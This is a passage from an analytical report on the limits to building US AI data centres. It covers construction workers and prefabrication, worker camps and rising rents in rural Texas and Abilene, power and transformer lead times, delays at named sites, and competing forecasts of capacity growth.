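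Construction at Abilene has gone better than those surveys would suggest. The builders planned to finish eight buildings of about 100 MW each by mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 824 MW in November suggests they were at most a few months late, and any delay may have had causes other than a shortage of workers. But the project started early and paid workers well, and later sites will have to compete with one another for the same crews.

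### Workers for the power plant

A data centre that generates its own power also needs people to build and run the power plant. Large combined-cycle plants need about half a construction worker per megawatt at their peak, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The 1,875 MW Guernsey plant in Ohio, for example, had close to 1,000. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the power plant accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the peak workforce on a gigawatt campus. That share seems high, since even a 1.5 GW plant would need only about 750 workers, or about 8% of the 9,000 at Abilene.

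Workers with the right skills are harder to find than you would expect from the numbers. Boilermakers assemble the high-pressure parts of the boiler that captures a turbine's exhaust heat. Pipe welders make joints that must pass an X-ray inspection, and millwrights align the turbine's shaft to within thousandths of an inch. The United States has only 10,200 boilermakers. About 800 leave the occupation each year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the total to shrink.

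Many on-site plants have no steam boiler, so they don't need boilermakers. Gas engines still need millwrights and electricians, so the power plant and the data centre it supplies compete for the same workers. Fuel cells need few of the scarcest trades. Bloom Energy trains its own staff to install and service most of its fuel cells, although nobody has yet installed them on the scale of the largest planned sites.

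The plant then needs operators day and night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes at least four people on 40-hour weeks, and about five after allowing for holidays and sickness. Ten posts would therefore require about 50 operators. Power plant operators, distributors and dispatchers, whom the Bureau groups together, earn a median of $105,080 a year, two-thirds more than electricians.

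Mechanics at a large engine plant also have to overhaul the upper parts of each engine, after 20,000 hours in Caterpillar's example schedule. A plant with 500 engines, each running 8,000 hours a year, would need about 200 of these overhauls a year, or four a week, on top of routine servicing and major overhauls. Some suppliers, including PROENERGY, have their own staff to build and operate plants, and Holbrook and colleagues say this increasingly influences buyers' choice of equipment.

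### Moving the work into factories

Prefabrication means making part of a building elsewhere and delivering it ready to install. A module is a complete prefabricated unit, such as a power room with its wiring, walls and roof. Bontigui and colleagues modelled the effect of using modules throughout a 50 MW data centre.

| | Built on site | Fully modular |
|---|---|---|
| Fit-out hours on site, per MW | 12,000 | 4,500 |
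| Construction time | 18–24 months | 12–18 months |
| Cost per MW, without chips | $14.6 million | $13.5 million |

For a gigawatt built over two years, the average fit-out crew would fall from 2,400 to 900. Licensed electricians' hours on site would fall even more, by about 85%. Some of the work would move to a factory, where people repeat the same task in good conditions. Factory wages are only about a dollar an hour lower than basic construction wages, so most of the labour saving comes from fewer hours.

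These estimates come from a model, and several companies that sell or use modules contributed to the report. The model's estimated saving for the whole building, about 36%, is still lower than the figures manufacturers advertise. Vertiv advertises savings of up to 85% and Schneider 60%, but those figures cover only particular parts of the job.

In its Houdini design, Amazon builds sections of a data hall in factories and delivers them by truck. Bontigui and colleagues report that this cuts the time to fit out a hall from as much as 15 weeks to two or three, but Amazon says little about total cost. At Abilene, Rosendin prefabricated 60% of the electrical infrastructure, so the site's 20 million hours already include some of the savings from prefabrication, and a similar campus could not save another 63%.

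Modules have several drawbacks:

- **Reliability.** Manufacturers say that more than 95% of factory work passes inspection the first time, compared with 60–70% on site. But some data centre operators and contractors told Bontigui and colleagues that modules have had reliability problems. If a module fails after delivery, electricians have to repair it on site and the owner can lose the time saved.
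- **Waiting time.** Vertiv's modules take more than 12 months to arrive, and designers have to settle the details before production starts.
- **Transport.** Loads wider than about 16 feet can need a bridge review of one to three weeks in each state they cross. One truck carrying a large backup-power module tipped over in West Virginia.
- **Testing.** Only the first of the five commissioning steps can take place entirely in the factory. The grid supply, generators and batteries come together only at the site, where full commissioning still takes three to eight months.

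Some projects meet very short schedules by cutting this testing, which makes failures more likely once customers are using the computers.

### Simpler designs, training and robots

Builders can also reduce the amount of work. At Abilene, Rosendin left out spare circuits that data centre owners often request but never use. The designers used only four types of wall panel, and crews enclosed each of the first two buildings in less than eight weeks. When the team had to replace some equipment, 84 office staff from several contractors helped revise the plans and cut a possible delay from 154 days to 28.

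Meta has simplified the shell even further by putting computers in large tents near Columbus, Ohio. It had eight standing by April 2026, nine months after announcing them. The site's first five permanent buildings took two to three years. The actual time saved is smaller than that difference, because a standing tent still needs power, cooling and testing. Tents require much less work from ironworkers and concrete crews but almost as much from electricians.

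Robots would probably be easiest to use on repetitive jobs such as drilling and lifting, and easier to use in factories than on crowded building sites. Wiring a cabinet or finding a fault is harder to automate. Software can already help with electrical design. Aran Industries says the tools it sells replace more than two months of work by several engineers with a few hours of computing and a review by one engineer.

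Training takes longer but adds workers. Wristen now hires teenagers straight from high school and says they make costly mistakes for the first four or five months. After that they are useful, though still years from a licence. Small firms have little reason to pay for this training if their trainees then leave for data centre jobs. Technology companies could solve this by funding apprenticeships at local contractors as well as on their own sites, but new apprentices would not qualify in time for campuses due to open before 2030.

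## Housing and moving workers at remote sites

High wages can draw electricians to a rural county, but they may find nowhere to live. In Dickens County, Texas, which covers 900 square miles, a planned camp for 1,500 data centre workers would nearly double the population, according to *AI 'man camps' offer golf, free steaks to lure workers in Texas*, a Bloomberg article reprinted by The Star. The peak crew at Abilene was six times as large as the workforce planned for this camp.

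### Why large sites move to rural counties

A gigawatt campus needs hundreds of acres and either a strong transmission line or enough gas for its own power plant. Cities rarely have all of this in one place. Simrit Dhinsa, a vice president at the data centre owner Galaxy Digital, says it is often easier to build a big AI campus in West Texas than to expand a metropolitan area's power supply, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Google, Microsoft, And Meta Are Building In West Texas*. Dhinsa also lists labour among the region's attractions, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Galaxy's own project in Dickens County needs the camp.

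Target Hospitality, the company that runs the camp, says more than two-thirds of planned American data centre development is in rural areas (*First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026)). It has a commercial interest in this claim, but several new projects are consistent with it. Crusoe is building at Childress and plans to start at Jayton in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas*. Both are small towns in the same part of Texas as Dickens County. Crews could move between the sites without travelling far, but projects with overlapping schedules will compete for worker housing as well as electricians.

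Data centres can meet local opposition even in sparsely populated areas, where developers may hope for fewer objections. *8 Data Centers Could Transform Small Texas County* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that developers have proposed eight data centres on more than 7,600 acres in a county southwest of Fort Worth, and that many residents oppose them.

### How a remote crew lives

Contractors recruit across the country and look for people who can cope with long periods away from home. Suffolk Construction, a large builder, told Bloomberg that it seeks husband-and-wife teams and has found many good recruits among military veterans.

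Employers pay for lodging in two main ways. Some give each worker a per diem, a daily allowance for a room and food. Workers can keep what they don't spend, so some sleep in their trucks. Others provide a free room and meals for as long as the person is working. In Louisiana, where Meta expects 5,000 to 7,000 construction workers, some residents of a camp near the site use their contractor's allowance to pay for their beds and meals.

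The Dickens County camp has a gym, a laundry, game rooms and a dining hall with a nine-week menu. Shuttle buses are common at such sites, and DataCenterPads provides housing near Abilene and transport to the site, according to Bisnow.

Water and sewage are harder to arrange. If each resident used 80 gallons of water a day, a 1,500-bed camp would need 120,000 gallons a day and produce nearly as much sewage. Without a sewer or a treatment plant, removing the sewage in 5,000-gallon trucks would take more than 20 loads a day. Civeo, another camp company, buys land near likely sites and gets permits for water, power and sewers before developers announce their projects.

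A small town's clinic and ambulances also have to serve thousands of extra people doing heavy work. Some developers have given money for this. Lozano Carver (2026), in *Data centers spend $340M to improve reputations in rural Texas*, lists the hospital in the Haskell area among the causes Google has supported.

Little public information is available on the work rotations that AI sites use. Mines and oil fields often have people work for two weeks and then go home for one. With ten-hour days, that averages 47 hours a week, slightly less than the 50 hours that Abilene's figures imply. A rotation can also reduce the number of beds needed. A gigawatt campus built in two years needs an average crew of about 4,000. On this rotation it would need about 4,300 people, but only 2,900 would be on site at once, so 2,900 beds could be enough if workers took turns using the rooms.

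### Camps from the oil industry

Worker camps became common during the shale oil boom of the 2010s. People often call them "man camps", although most accept women. They range from trailer parks with water and electricity to rows of factory-built rooms and two-storey wooden apartment blocks.

Camp companies had many empty beds when data centre developers began looking for worker housing. Target Hospitality had lost a $168 million-a-year government contract to house migrants, and customers were using only 49% of its beds in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were using 77%, according to Target Hospitality (2026), partly because the company had reopened a migrant detention centre. Since January 2026 it has signed contracts for data centres, power plants and other industrial projects that total more than 10,000 beds, only slightly more than one crew the size of Abilene's would need.

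The time a camp takes to open depends mostly on its size:

- Civeo says it can have a basic camp running in 90 to 120 days.
- Target Hospitality announced the first 250 beds in Dickens County on 18 August 2025 and had finished them by 6 November, according to Target Hospitality (2025). It may have started work before the announcement.
- Its two largest new camps, with 4,000 and 3,370 beds, will each take a year or more to complete, though the first residents can move in earlier.

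A camp need not delay a project if the developer orders it on the day the land is cleared. Groundworks and the shell take at least six months, so the first beds should be ready before the fit-out, which needs many more workers. Some developers order too late. In January 2026 a customer asked the camp builder Atco for 2,000 beds by April, which an executive told Bloomberg was "just not possible".

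Developers who can't wait for a large camp can pay for interim housing, which Target Hospitality is already supplying to one customer, according to The Motley Fool's *Target Hospitality (TH) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The company has also reserved production time at the factories that make its rooms, much as turbine buyers reserve manufacturing slots.

### What the Dickens County camp costs

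Galaxy plans to turn its former Bitcoin mine in Dickens County into a 1.6 GW data centre. Bloomberg reported that Target Hospitality had signed a $43 million contract for 250 beds there and two more contracts, worth a combined $89 million, for another 800. The total is $132 million for 1,050 beds.

The company's announcements support these figures but do not name the county or the customer. Target Hospitality (2025) says the $43 million contract is for a data centre campus in the "Southwestern United States". Target Hospitality (2026) puts the last 400 beds at $49 million and the whole camp at more than $130 million. The company's March results give about $134 million through May 2028 (Target Hospitality, 2026). These are minimum payments, so the final bill could be higher.

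The table compares the camp with the company's other recent contracts, listed in Target Hospitality (2026). The daily cost per bed is the minimum payment divided by the number of beds and the number of days in the contract. This understates the cost for the two largest camps, because their beds will open in stages. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Camp | Beds | Minimum payment | Cost per bed per day | Target Hospitality's investment per bed |
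|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens County, first contract | 250 | $43 million | about $250 | $24,000–36,000 |
| Dickens County, last expansion | 400 | $49 million | $168 | $38,000–45,000 |
| AI site, location undisclosed | 3,370 | $750 million | $152 | about $60,000 |
| Data centre, North Texas | 4,000 | $550 million | $75 | — |
| Power plant for AI, West Texas | 1,400 | $129 million | $64 | $1,400–3,600 |
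| Power plant, Pecos | 400 | $23 million | $73 | $5,000–7,500 |

The two power plant camps are cheap because they reuse existing oil-field camps. Their rates are close to the average of $72 a day the company charges in its oil-field business. As the remaining empty camps fill up, more developers will have to pay for new rooms.

At $168 a day, a bed costs about $61,000 a year. That adds nearly 40% to the cost of employing a site electrician, which is about $157,000 for 2,500 hours at $63 an hour. A data centre owner can afford this more easily than a contractor building a school, because housing is a small share of the project's cost. At an assumed $20 million per megawatt, the Dickens County project would cost $32 billion, and the camp contracts would be 0.4% of that. The share would be 0.6% at the $14.6 million per megawatt that Bontigui and colleagues estimate for a data centre without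 chips, and 0.2% at Colossus 2's cost with chips.

These percentages understate the full cost of housing, because the camp is too small for the whole job. If its 1,050 residents each worked 2,500 hours a year, they could build only about 130 MW a year at the 20,000 hours per megawatt estimated from Abilene. Galaxy must be housing other workers elsewhere, building slowly, or saving labour by reusing parts of the Bitcoin mine. Housing everyone needed for 1.6 GW would take about 12,800 bed-years and cost roughly $785 million, or 2.5% of $32 billion.

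A company trying to open sooner can afford even the $132 million, because a site like Colossus 2 loses that much in a week of standing idle. The cost of housing workers is therefore unlikely to stop a large AI project. But a camp, like higher pay, mostly draws workers from other sites.

### Travel, fatigue and turnover

No good public data compare injuries or turnover at data centre sites with and without camps. The closest comparison is with oil fields and mines. Road crashes have long been a leading cause of death at work in American oil and gas extraction, partly because workers drive long distances after long shifts. Someone who works ten hours and drives 90 minutes each way has only 11 hours left for meals, washing and sleep. Living in a camp beside the site would add three hours to that.

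Savings on travel can also offset part of the cost of a camp. If an employer pays a worker $63 an hour for two hours of travel a day, five days a week, the travel costs $630 a week, about half the $1,176 weekly cost of a camp bed. The camp would be cheaper overall if a room and meals elsewhere cost more than $78 a day. If travel is unpaid, the employer saves less, but more workers may quit because of the long drive.

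The direct loss from turnover is probably modest. If 5% of a 1,000-person crew left each month and each post stayed empty for three weeks, the site would lose the work of about 36 people over a year. Halving the turnover would recover the work of about 18. The loss is greater when an experienced supervisor leaves, or when a whole team leaves for a better offer at another site.

Oil-field camps had a reputation for being rough, and Bloomberg notes that studies have linked them to increased crime. Target Hospitality and its rivals say the new camps are different. The new camps are better equipped, but most opened too recently to tell whether they are safer.

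### Abilene's housing market

Many of the workers building OpenAI's site in Abilene have competed with residents for the city's existing houses, apartments and hotels. The average rent there reached almost $2,600 a month in August 2026, nearly 50% more than a year earlier and higher than in Austin, according to Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026), citing Zillow. One tenant said his landlord had refused to renew his lease in order to let the house to visitors for $7,000 a month.

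Abilene Christian University said in June that more than 100 incoming students had nowhere to live, and it planned to reopen a residence hall it had meant to demolish. Michael Prado, a case manager at a homeless shelter, said that finding someone a home used to take just over a month and now takes up to six months. More families with children have come to him for help after losing their homes.

The data centre is probably the main cause of the sudden rise in rents, but Abilene already had a housing shortage, with three universities and an Air Force base that is due to expand. The evidence that it has raised house prices is weaker. A local estate agent puts the median price at about $342,000, up 37% from $250,000 six years earlier, according to KNBA's *As data centers spread, not all U.S. housing markets react the same* (2026), but prices rose sharply across the country over the same period.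 KNBA also describes a National Association of Realtors study that found no single pattern in how data centres affect local housing. The study looked at finished data centres, whereas Abilene's problems come from construction.

New houses could ease the shortage, but builders are finishing them more slowly because the data centre has hired away electricians. The Texas Tribune reported that one builder's electrical subcontractor lost two lead workers and several helpers to the site.

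A large camp might have protected renters. At the Dickens County rate, housing half of Abilene's 9,000 workers would have cost about $276 million a year, which the site's owners could have afforded.

The gains to local business have been uneven. A brewery employee told Texas Public Radio that trade had clearly picked up, but staff at a theatre, a coffee shop and a delicatessen had noticed no change. Oracle says Abilene will receive about $30 million a year, even though the city granted the project an 85% tax abatement. If rents have risen by about $870 a month, $30 million would cover the increase for fewer than 2,900 households for a year. This comparison exaggerates the immediate loss, because many tenants still have older, cheaper leases. But renters are already paying more, and much of the tax revenue will come over decades.

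### Local objections and developers' answers

In Dickens County, sales tax receipts almost tripled in three years to $494,000, and Galaxy became the largest employer and taxpayer. County Judge Kevin Brendle, the top elected official, says that residents now queue at the grocery store and that heavy vehicles damage the old roads. He also expects some of the gains to disappear when construction ends.

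Other towns have started to object before construction begins. In Graham, Texas, a housing study found about 30 vacant houses, while opponents of a proposed data centre expect 3,000 to 4,000 temporary workers. Olney Enterprise's *Data Center Boom Could Magnify Graham Housing Shortage* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed that estimate, but even a quarter as many workers would far outnumber the vacant houses.

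Tax breaks are another grievance. The Texas Tribune's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in local taxes* (2026) found 53 local agreements that guarantee a total of only 465 jobs. El Paso's deal with Meta accounts for more than half of the forgone taxes. It waives 80% of the property tax for 35 years and requires 50 jobs, though the city still expects about $16.7 million a year. However, *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue* (Cobler, 2026) reports a study projecting that data centres will bring in that amount each year by 2028.

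Developers cite this revenue and also make donations. Lozano Carver counted more than $343 million in donations and investments across Texas, much of it in places that had opposed data centres. They include a $3 million water tower in the town of Turkey and $38 million for water infrastructure in Temple. Such projects can relieve some strain on public services but don't provide housing for construction workers.

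Camp companies say their camps reduce the pressure on nearby towns, which is plausible if the beds open before most of the crew arrives. Residents could use permanent housing after the crew leaves, but it is hard to build the right amount. One Graham resident suggested that a developer might build about 100 apartments for $15 million, which would house only a small part of the expected workforce. At Abilene, Oracle expects about 1,000 long-term jobs, so if homes were built for all 9,000 construction workers, most would need other tenants soon after construction ended.

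## How far these limits slow the growth of AI computing

A large project faces most of these limits at once, so its delay depends on how they overlap. If the turbines take four years to arrive, a transformer that takes three adds no further delay.

### One site, three sources of power

Suppose a developer starts work in January 2027 on a site that needs 1 GW, including cooling and losses. It can connect to the grid, buy heavy-duty turbines or buy gas engines. The wait for a large turbine is now four to five years, and the table uses the middle of that range. For engines and air permits, it uses the slow end of the range. The 29 months for buildings is based on Abilene, where Cleanview dates the first land clearing to June 2024 and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site at 824 MW of IT load on 1 November 2026. The installation times are assumptions.

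The developer applies for permits and orders equipment in the first month, but the utility doesn't order its transformers until it has a contract. The engines are next to the data halls, so they don't need high-voltage transformers.

| Months | Grid connection | Heavy-duty turbines | Gas engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid study and contract | 12 | — | — |
| Air permit | — | 24 | 24 |
| Delivery of generators | — | 54 | 24 |
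| Delivery of high-voltage transformers | 30 | 33 | — |
| Gas pipeline | — | 19 | 19 |
| Installing and testing the power supply | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Power ready | month 48 | month 66 | month 30 |
| Buildings, cooling and chips ready | month 29 | month 29 | month 29 |
| Site at full power | end of 2030 | mid-2032 | mid-2029 |

The tasks in the engine column total 102 months, but most of them run in parallel, so the site opens in month 30.

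The grid column is optimistic for crowded areas. Data centres in Northern Virginia wait up to seven years for power, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives waits of seven to ten years for several metropolitan areas. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) also describes utilities that agree to supply 500 MW in 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because they cannot get transformers and breakers sooner.

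PJM's forecasting consultant found that recent projects took about 36 months from order to operation, S&P Global reported. The turbine column shows a slower pace because those buyers ordered when the queue was shorter.

### What happens when the longest delay goes

The developer in the turbine column could buy another customer's place in the queue and receive its turbines in month 12. The turbines would arrive 42 months sooner, but the site would open only 27 months sooner, because the step-up transformers would still arrive in month 33 and take an assumed six months to install. The table shows the effect of removing one delay after another.

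| Change | Months cut from the task | Site opens | What then sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | month 66 | Turbines |
| Buy a turbine slot for month 12 | 42 | month 39 | Transformers |
| Find transformers that arrive in 14 months | 19 | month 36 | Air permit |
| Build where a permit takes 6 months | 18 | month 29 | Buildings |
| Use modular buildings | 6 | month 24 | Turbines again |

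Together, the changes shorten individual tasks by a total of 85 months and bring the opening forward by 42 months. Without the first change, the others would cut 43 months from their tasks, but the data centre would still open in month 66.

A long wait for one small part can undo these savings, because a transformer cannot leave the factory without it. Knuhtsen and colleagues report quoted delivery times of three to five years for the bushings (insulated terminals) of one manufacturer's tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage.

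### How quickly large sites have opened

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power, which is roughly 710 to 830 MW of IT load. It had found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach that size after construction started. The table compares its forecasts with its later records, including *AI data centers updates*.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate of IT load | Delay |
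|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | about 910 MW by late March | up to 3 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 490 MW in early April, 946 MW in mid-June | 2–4 months |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026 | 636 MW in late November | at least 8 months |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW in late November | at least 6 months |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW by 1 November | about 4 months |

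The two longest delays, at Fayetteville and Prometheus, are the least certain, because both sites are close to the threshold and Epoch AI's estimates can easily be off by a fifth. Epoch AI called Fayetteville a borderline case from the start. Part of the shortfall at Prometheus comes from a correction in April 2026, when Epoch AI removed five older data centres and a tent from the site's total, according to its *Changelog*.

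The delay at Abilene is clearer. In April, Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running there. Epoch AI therefore moved its date for reaching 600 MW from 1 April to late May, and its date for the last two buildings from July to November. Oracle said in September that six of the eight buildings had been delivered, according to the data centre directory Baxtel. The last two met the revised November date.

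Even xAI, the fastest builder, missed early expectations for its Colossus 2 site. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported SemiAnalysis's finding that the site had reached 200 MW in six months, compared with about 15 months for similar sites. SemiAnalysis also found that a gigawatt was possible three months later. Reaching a gigawatt took at least another six months. The site has kept growing, and Epoch AI now estimates its IT load at 1,246 MW, larger than New Carlisle's.

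Later stages can also be delayed. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle's next block of chips to start on 21 June, but it did not record the start until 19 October.

Delays at smaller projects had several causes. DataOne, which was building its first American data centre for the cloud company Nebius in New Jersey, promised 50 MW in four months, but Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took 10 or 11. Late deliveries added two months. The shell went up very quickly, but installing the power and cooling equipment took much longer. At Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, permits, bad weather and a redesign for new NVIDIA racks contributed to a missed deadline.

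Build times are still improving on average. SynMax's *Data center construction trends 2025-2027* finds that the median build time fell by five months in 2025. A project can therefore run behind schedule and still be built faster than one from two years earlier. SynMax sells satellite analysis, and its median leaves out the fastest projects and the worst delays.

### Announced and finished capacity

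Developers have announced more than 200 GW of data centres worldwide, according to TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026). The 99 AI sites in Epoch AI's database, some of them still under construction, total 15.7 GW of IT load, or 20.4 GW with cooling and losses. The database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing in September, so the true total is perhaps twice as large, still far below the announced capacity.

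OpenAI's Stargate programme also has a large gap between planned and operating capacity. In April 2026 it had 0.3 GW operating, and Epoch AI projected that it would exceed 9 GW by 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists 1.4 GW of planned IT load at the site and none in operation by July 2026, eleven months after land clearing began. By comparison, Colossus 2 had its first 239 MW operating in under eight months.

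Companies also take over projects that others drop. Oracle and OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene in March 2026, and Microsoft leased the two extra buildings. The buildings will still hold computers, although a list of OpenAI's projects would show a cancellation.

### Is half of 2026's capacity late or cancelled?

In spring 2026 many news sites reported that about half of the American data centres due that year would be late or cancelled. The claim goes back to the research firm Sightline Climate. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports Sightline's original finding that 30–50% of large projects due in 2026 would probably be late. Sightline counted 140 projects worldwide, totalling at least 16 GW, of which only 5 GW was under construction. A large site usually takes more than a year to get power after receiving its permits, so most of the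 other 11 GW could not open in time.

The finding changed as others repeated it. On 1 April Bloomberg used Sightline's American figures, about 12 GW due in 2026 and a third of it under construction, and blamed a shortage of electrical equipment. Semafor (2026) summarised Bloomberg as saying that nearly half of the projects would be "delayed or canceled". Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026) stated the forecast as fact in its headline, although the article called it a projection. Sightline had found only nine cancelled projects in its database, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) noted that most of the affected projects faced delays.

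Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis object that Sightline takes developers' dates too seriously. One of their examples is Data City, a 5 GW Texas campus that was supposed to open 300 MW in 2026 and shows no sign of construction. Another is the Cloudburst campus near San Marcos, where some estimates count all 1.2 GW as due in 2026, although the developer promised only 50 MW that year. SemiAnalysis places such projects in 2028 or later, so its forecast doesn't change when they fail to open in 2026.

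| | Sightline Climate | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts as due in 2026 | Projects whose developers gave that date | Projects it judges able to open by then |
| When a project counts as late | It misses the developer's date | It misses SemiAnalysis's own date |
| Main result | 30–50% probably late | Year-end forecast changed by about 1% for big cloud companies' own sites and under 5% for rented ones in six months |

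Both results can be right, because half of the promised capacity may be late while the capacity that a careful analyst expected arrives roughly on time. SemiAnalysis's forecast already allows for slow construction, so its steadiness doesn't mean that power and equipment cause no delay.

Sightline's count of capacity under construction does look low. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 and Abilene alone added about 1.6 GW of IT load between January and November 2026. Cooling and losses bring that to over 2 GW, nearly half of what Sightline counted under construction worldwide. Knuhtsen and colleagues say two cloud companies together have more than 5 GW under construction, though readers can't check this figure either.

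But SemiAnalysis is too quick to attribute serious delays to inexperienced developers. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* describes a SynMax satellite study of sites where work had already begun, including some for OpenAI. OpenAI and Oracle both denied that their projects were late. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle reportedly delays several new OpenAI data centers because of shortages* cites a Bloomberg report that Oracle had moved some of OpenAI's data centres from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of workers and materials.

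SemiAnalysis has also revised its own dates. In June 2026 it moved its date for first power at Project Jupiter in New Mexico to 2029. By September it had brought its date for full power forward to mid-2028.

### How much capacity will the United States add?

Forecasts are hard to compare because some give the total in a certain year and others the amount added.

| Forecast | Made in | What it covers | Amount |
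|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | Power needed for American AI in 2028 | at least 50 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS | 2025 | American data centres in development that could open by 2030 | over 80 GW |
| SemiAnalysis | June 2026 | Added in the United States each year | 21 GW in 2026, 84 GW in 2030 |
| TechInsights | April 2026 | Added worldwide over five years | over 100 GW |

If additions grew steadily between SemiAnalysis's two figures, the United States would add about 236 GW in five years, more than twice the minimum that TechInsights expects for the whole world. SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2030 alone is about as large as the total by 2030 that it had forecast a year earlier.

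The limits described so far make 84 GW in one year hard to believe:

- **Power.** Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the grid to gain barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising above 20 GW by 2030. Even if data centres got 20 GW, they would have to generate the other 64 GW on site. SemiAnalysis expects only about 3 GW of IT load to run on on-site power at the end of 2026.
- **Workers.** After cooling and losses, 84 GW would support about 65 GW of IT load. At the 8,000 worker-years per gigawatt estimated from Abilene, that would take around 180,000 electricians, or 22% of the trade. Prefabrication might reduce this to about 14%.
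- **Money.** Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that price, 84 GW would cost $2.5 trillion, about 8% of the American economy.

At the same price, the 21 GW forecast for 2026 would cost $630 billion, close to the $650 billion or more that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend that year. This makes the 2026 forecast at least plausible, although ordinary data centres cost less than AI sites and the companies spend some of their money abroad. The 2030 forecast is better read as the capacity customers might want if suppliers could keep up.

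### Does power, chips or money run out first?

CSIS argues that electricity is the tightest limit on American AI computing. Its main evidence is that big cloud companies could not get enough power to run the chips they already owned, and that xAI paid much more for mobile generators than grid power would have cost. CSIS says the shortage appeared suddenly because the lack of growth in reliable capacity did no harm until demand began to grow. American nameplate capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, but much of the addition was wind and solar, which replaced more dependable coal plants. Accredited capacity, the amount planners can count on in the worst hour, stayed flat or fell.

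Musk also thinks electricity is the limit, and traces the shortage to turbine blades. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* also identifies electricity as the limit, but attributes the shortage to the queue for grid connections rather than a lack of generation. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. The article quotes the heads of NVIDIA, Meta and OpenAI, who all say energy limits AI. They know their businesses, but they also gain if governments speed up permits.

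SemiAnalysis agrees that the grid is short of power but thinks developers can get around the shortage. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that overcoming the big manufacturers' limited turbine supply "proved far easier than many had feared", because buyers turned to fuel cells, gas engines and used turbines. Customers have also relaxed their reliability standards, which makes on-site power much cheaper. Many of Meta's own AI data centres, for example, have no backup generators and aim to be available only 99% of the time, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year.

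This is good evidence that developers can order generators without waiting for a heavy-duty turbine, but weaker evidence that they can run them, since on-site plants have so far supplied little power. Order books for the substitutes are also filling up, and the queue for new aeroderivative turbines already runs past 2030.

Epoch AI's publications differ on how much power will limit AI computing. Its December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. An earlier Epoch AI study, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, found that power was more likely than chips or capital to be an obstacle for the largest sites. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* concludes that a national project could secure enough power that chips would limit it first,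 but that project would have government help with permits and power, which private developers can't assume.

Chip supply could become the limit if the power shortage eased. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years, compared with one to three for a very large data centre. Existing factories can add equipment in about two years, so the longer wait matters only once they are full. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from three companies, and a shortage of it would leave finished processors unused.

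Money has not yet been the main obstacle. An August 2026 study of Anthropic, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. But the same page shows that five large technology companies were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations earned. Further growth would then depend on lenders or investors, who could withdraw funding faster than a factory could close.

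Idle equipment is the best sign of which input is scarce. Chips in a warehouse mean that power or buildings are late, and an empty hall with power means that chips or customers have not arrived. CSIS described chips that lacked power in 2025. The scarce input can differ between companies and change within a year, so knowing what a particular site lacks is more useful than a general ranking of inputs.

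### What a delay costs in computing

If computing capacity grows by a factor *g* each year and every new site opens *s* years late, the capacity at any date is:

Capacity with the delay = planned capacity / g^s

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing stock has grown about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a one-year delay leaves 55% less capacity than planned, and a four-month delay, like Abilene's, leaves 23% less. The loss is large because most of the capacity planned for next year doesn't exist yet.

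Only some sites are late. Sightline found that 26% of projects were late in 2025. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing and plans to have 220 a year later. If 26% of the new capacity slips by a year, the company will have 189 units, 14% less than planned. If half of it slips, the shortfall is 27%. Many delays last only a few months, so these figures are closer to the worst case.

A site that opens a year late can use chips that do about 40% more computing per watt, which makes up for some of the computing lost to the delay.

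| Units of computing | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites on time | 100 | 220 | 484 |
| New sites a year late, with the original chips | 100 | 100 | 220 |
| New sites a year late, with chips 40% better | 100 | 100 | 268 |

In the last row, the company is 45% short of its plan, instead of 55%, after two years. It gains nothing in the first year unless it also replaces chips at sites that already have power.

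A one-time delay postpones growth in AI computing but doesn't change its rate. Growth slows only if waits keep getting longer, as Epoch AI expected in 2025 when it estimated that each tenfold increase in scale would add about a year to lead times. If computing grows 2.2 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. An extra year would make that 3.9 years and reduce growth to 1.8 times a year.

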